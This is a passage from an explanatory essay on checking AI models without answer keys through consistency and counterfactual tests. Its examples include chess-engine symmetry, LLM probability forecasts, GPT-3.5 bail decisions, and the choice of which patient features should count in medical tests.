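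Fluri and colleagues first tested chess programs, which play too well for any person to check their assessment of a position. But even a beginner can see that rotating a board without pawns does not change who is winning, provided that neither side can castle. One of these programs, Leela Chess Zero, rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. On 200,000 positions without pawns or castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

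They then tested language models' forecasts. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of questions, and GPT-3.5's on 52.6%. Instructing GPT-4 to consider both versions of a question before answering cut its rate to 2.9%. But its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent, so improving one kind of consistency does not necessarily improve another.

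In a legal test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, then asked again after altering their criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it after the researchers made the record worse. Selective labels make bail decisions hard to check against outcomes, but this test relied only on the rule that an additional crime should not improve a defendant's chance of bail.

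### Consistency and accuracy

Disagreement between a model's answers can put a lower limit on its error rate without an answer key. In Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiment, DeepSeek-R1 gave different answers to the original and reworded versions of 14.1% of the exam questions. Each question has one right answer, so if the rewording preserved the meaning, at least one answer in each of these pairs was wrong, and so were at least 7% of the model's answers across both versions.

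The true error rate may be far higher, because this calculation doesn't count any mistake that the model repeats. The copying model labels an atypical scan healthy, and would presumably do so again if a tester mirrored the scan or brightened it slightly. Because it doesn't make the experts' random slips, it would look more consistent than they do while missing the same 50 patients.

Consistency can still be a useful sign of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) checked newer models' forecasts against ten rules of probability and against what later happened. One rule requires that the probability of two events together equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Models that broke this rule less tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites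 and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions. The study covered only a limited number of models, and part of any correlation may arise because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Consistency becomes a weaker sign of accuracy when a developer optimises for it. A model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks but is useless as a forecaster. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. This improved its results on the checks they targeted, but did not reliably improve its results on other checks or the accuracy of its forecasts.

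### Deciding which features should matter

A counterfactual check is only as good as the rule behind it. The rules of chess and probability leave little room for dispute, but medical rules often depend on expert opinion. Young and Matthews left 22 patients out of their sex-swap test, including some with pregnancy or prostate complaints, because changing the patient's sex would make no medical sense. They kept patients with abdominal pain, which in a young woman can be a sign of a pregnancy outside the womb, an emergency. A model that rates her as more urgent than a man with the same vital signs may be right, but in this test the difference counts as a sign of bias. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only how sensitive a model is to a feature, without judging whether it should be.

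Experts can also share a mistaken view of what should affect a decision. For years, American laboratories estimated kidney function with formulas that gave Black patients higher values than other patients with the same blood test results, which could delay specialist care. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula that leaves out race. A tester following standard practice in 2015 would have expected the estimate to change with the patient's race and marked down a model that ignored it. The profession's mistake would have entered the test through this rule instead of through the labels. Critics could have found it more easily there, since they would have had one stated rule to challenge instead of a habit spread across thousands of labels.
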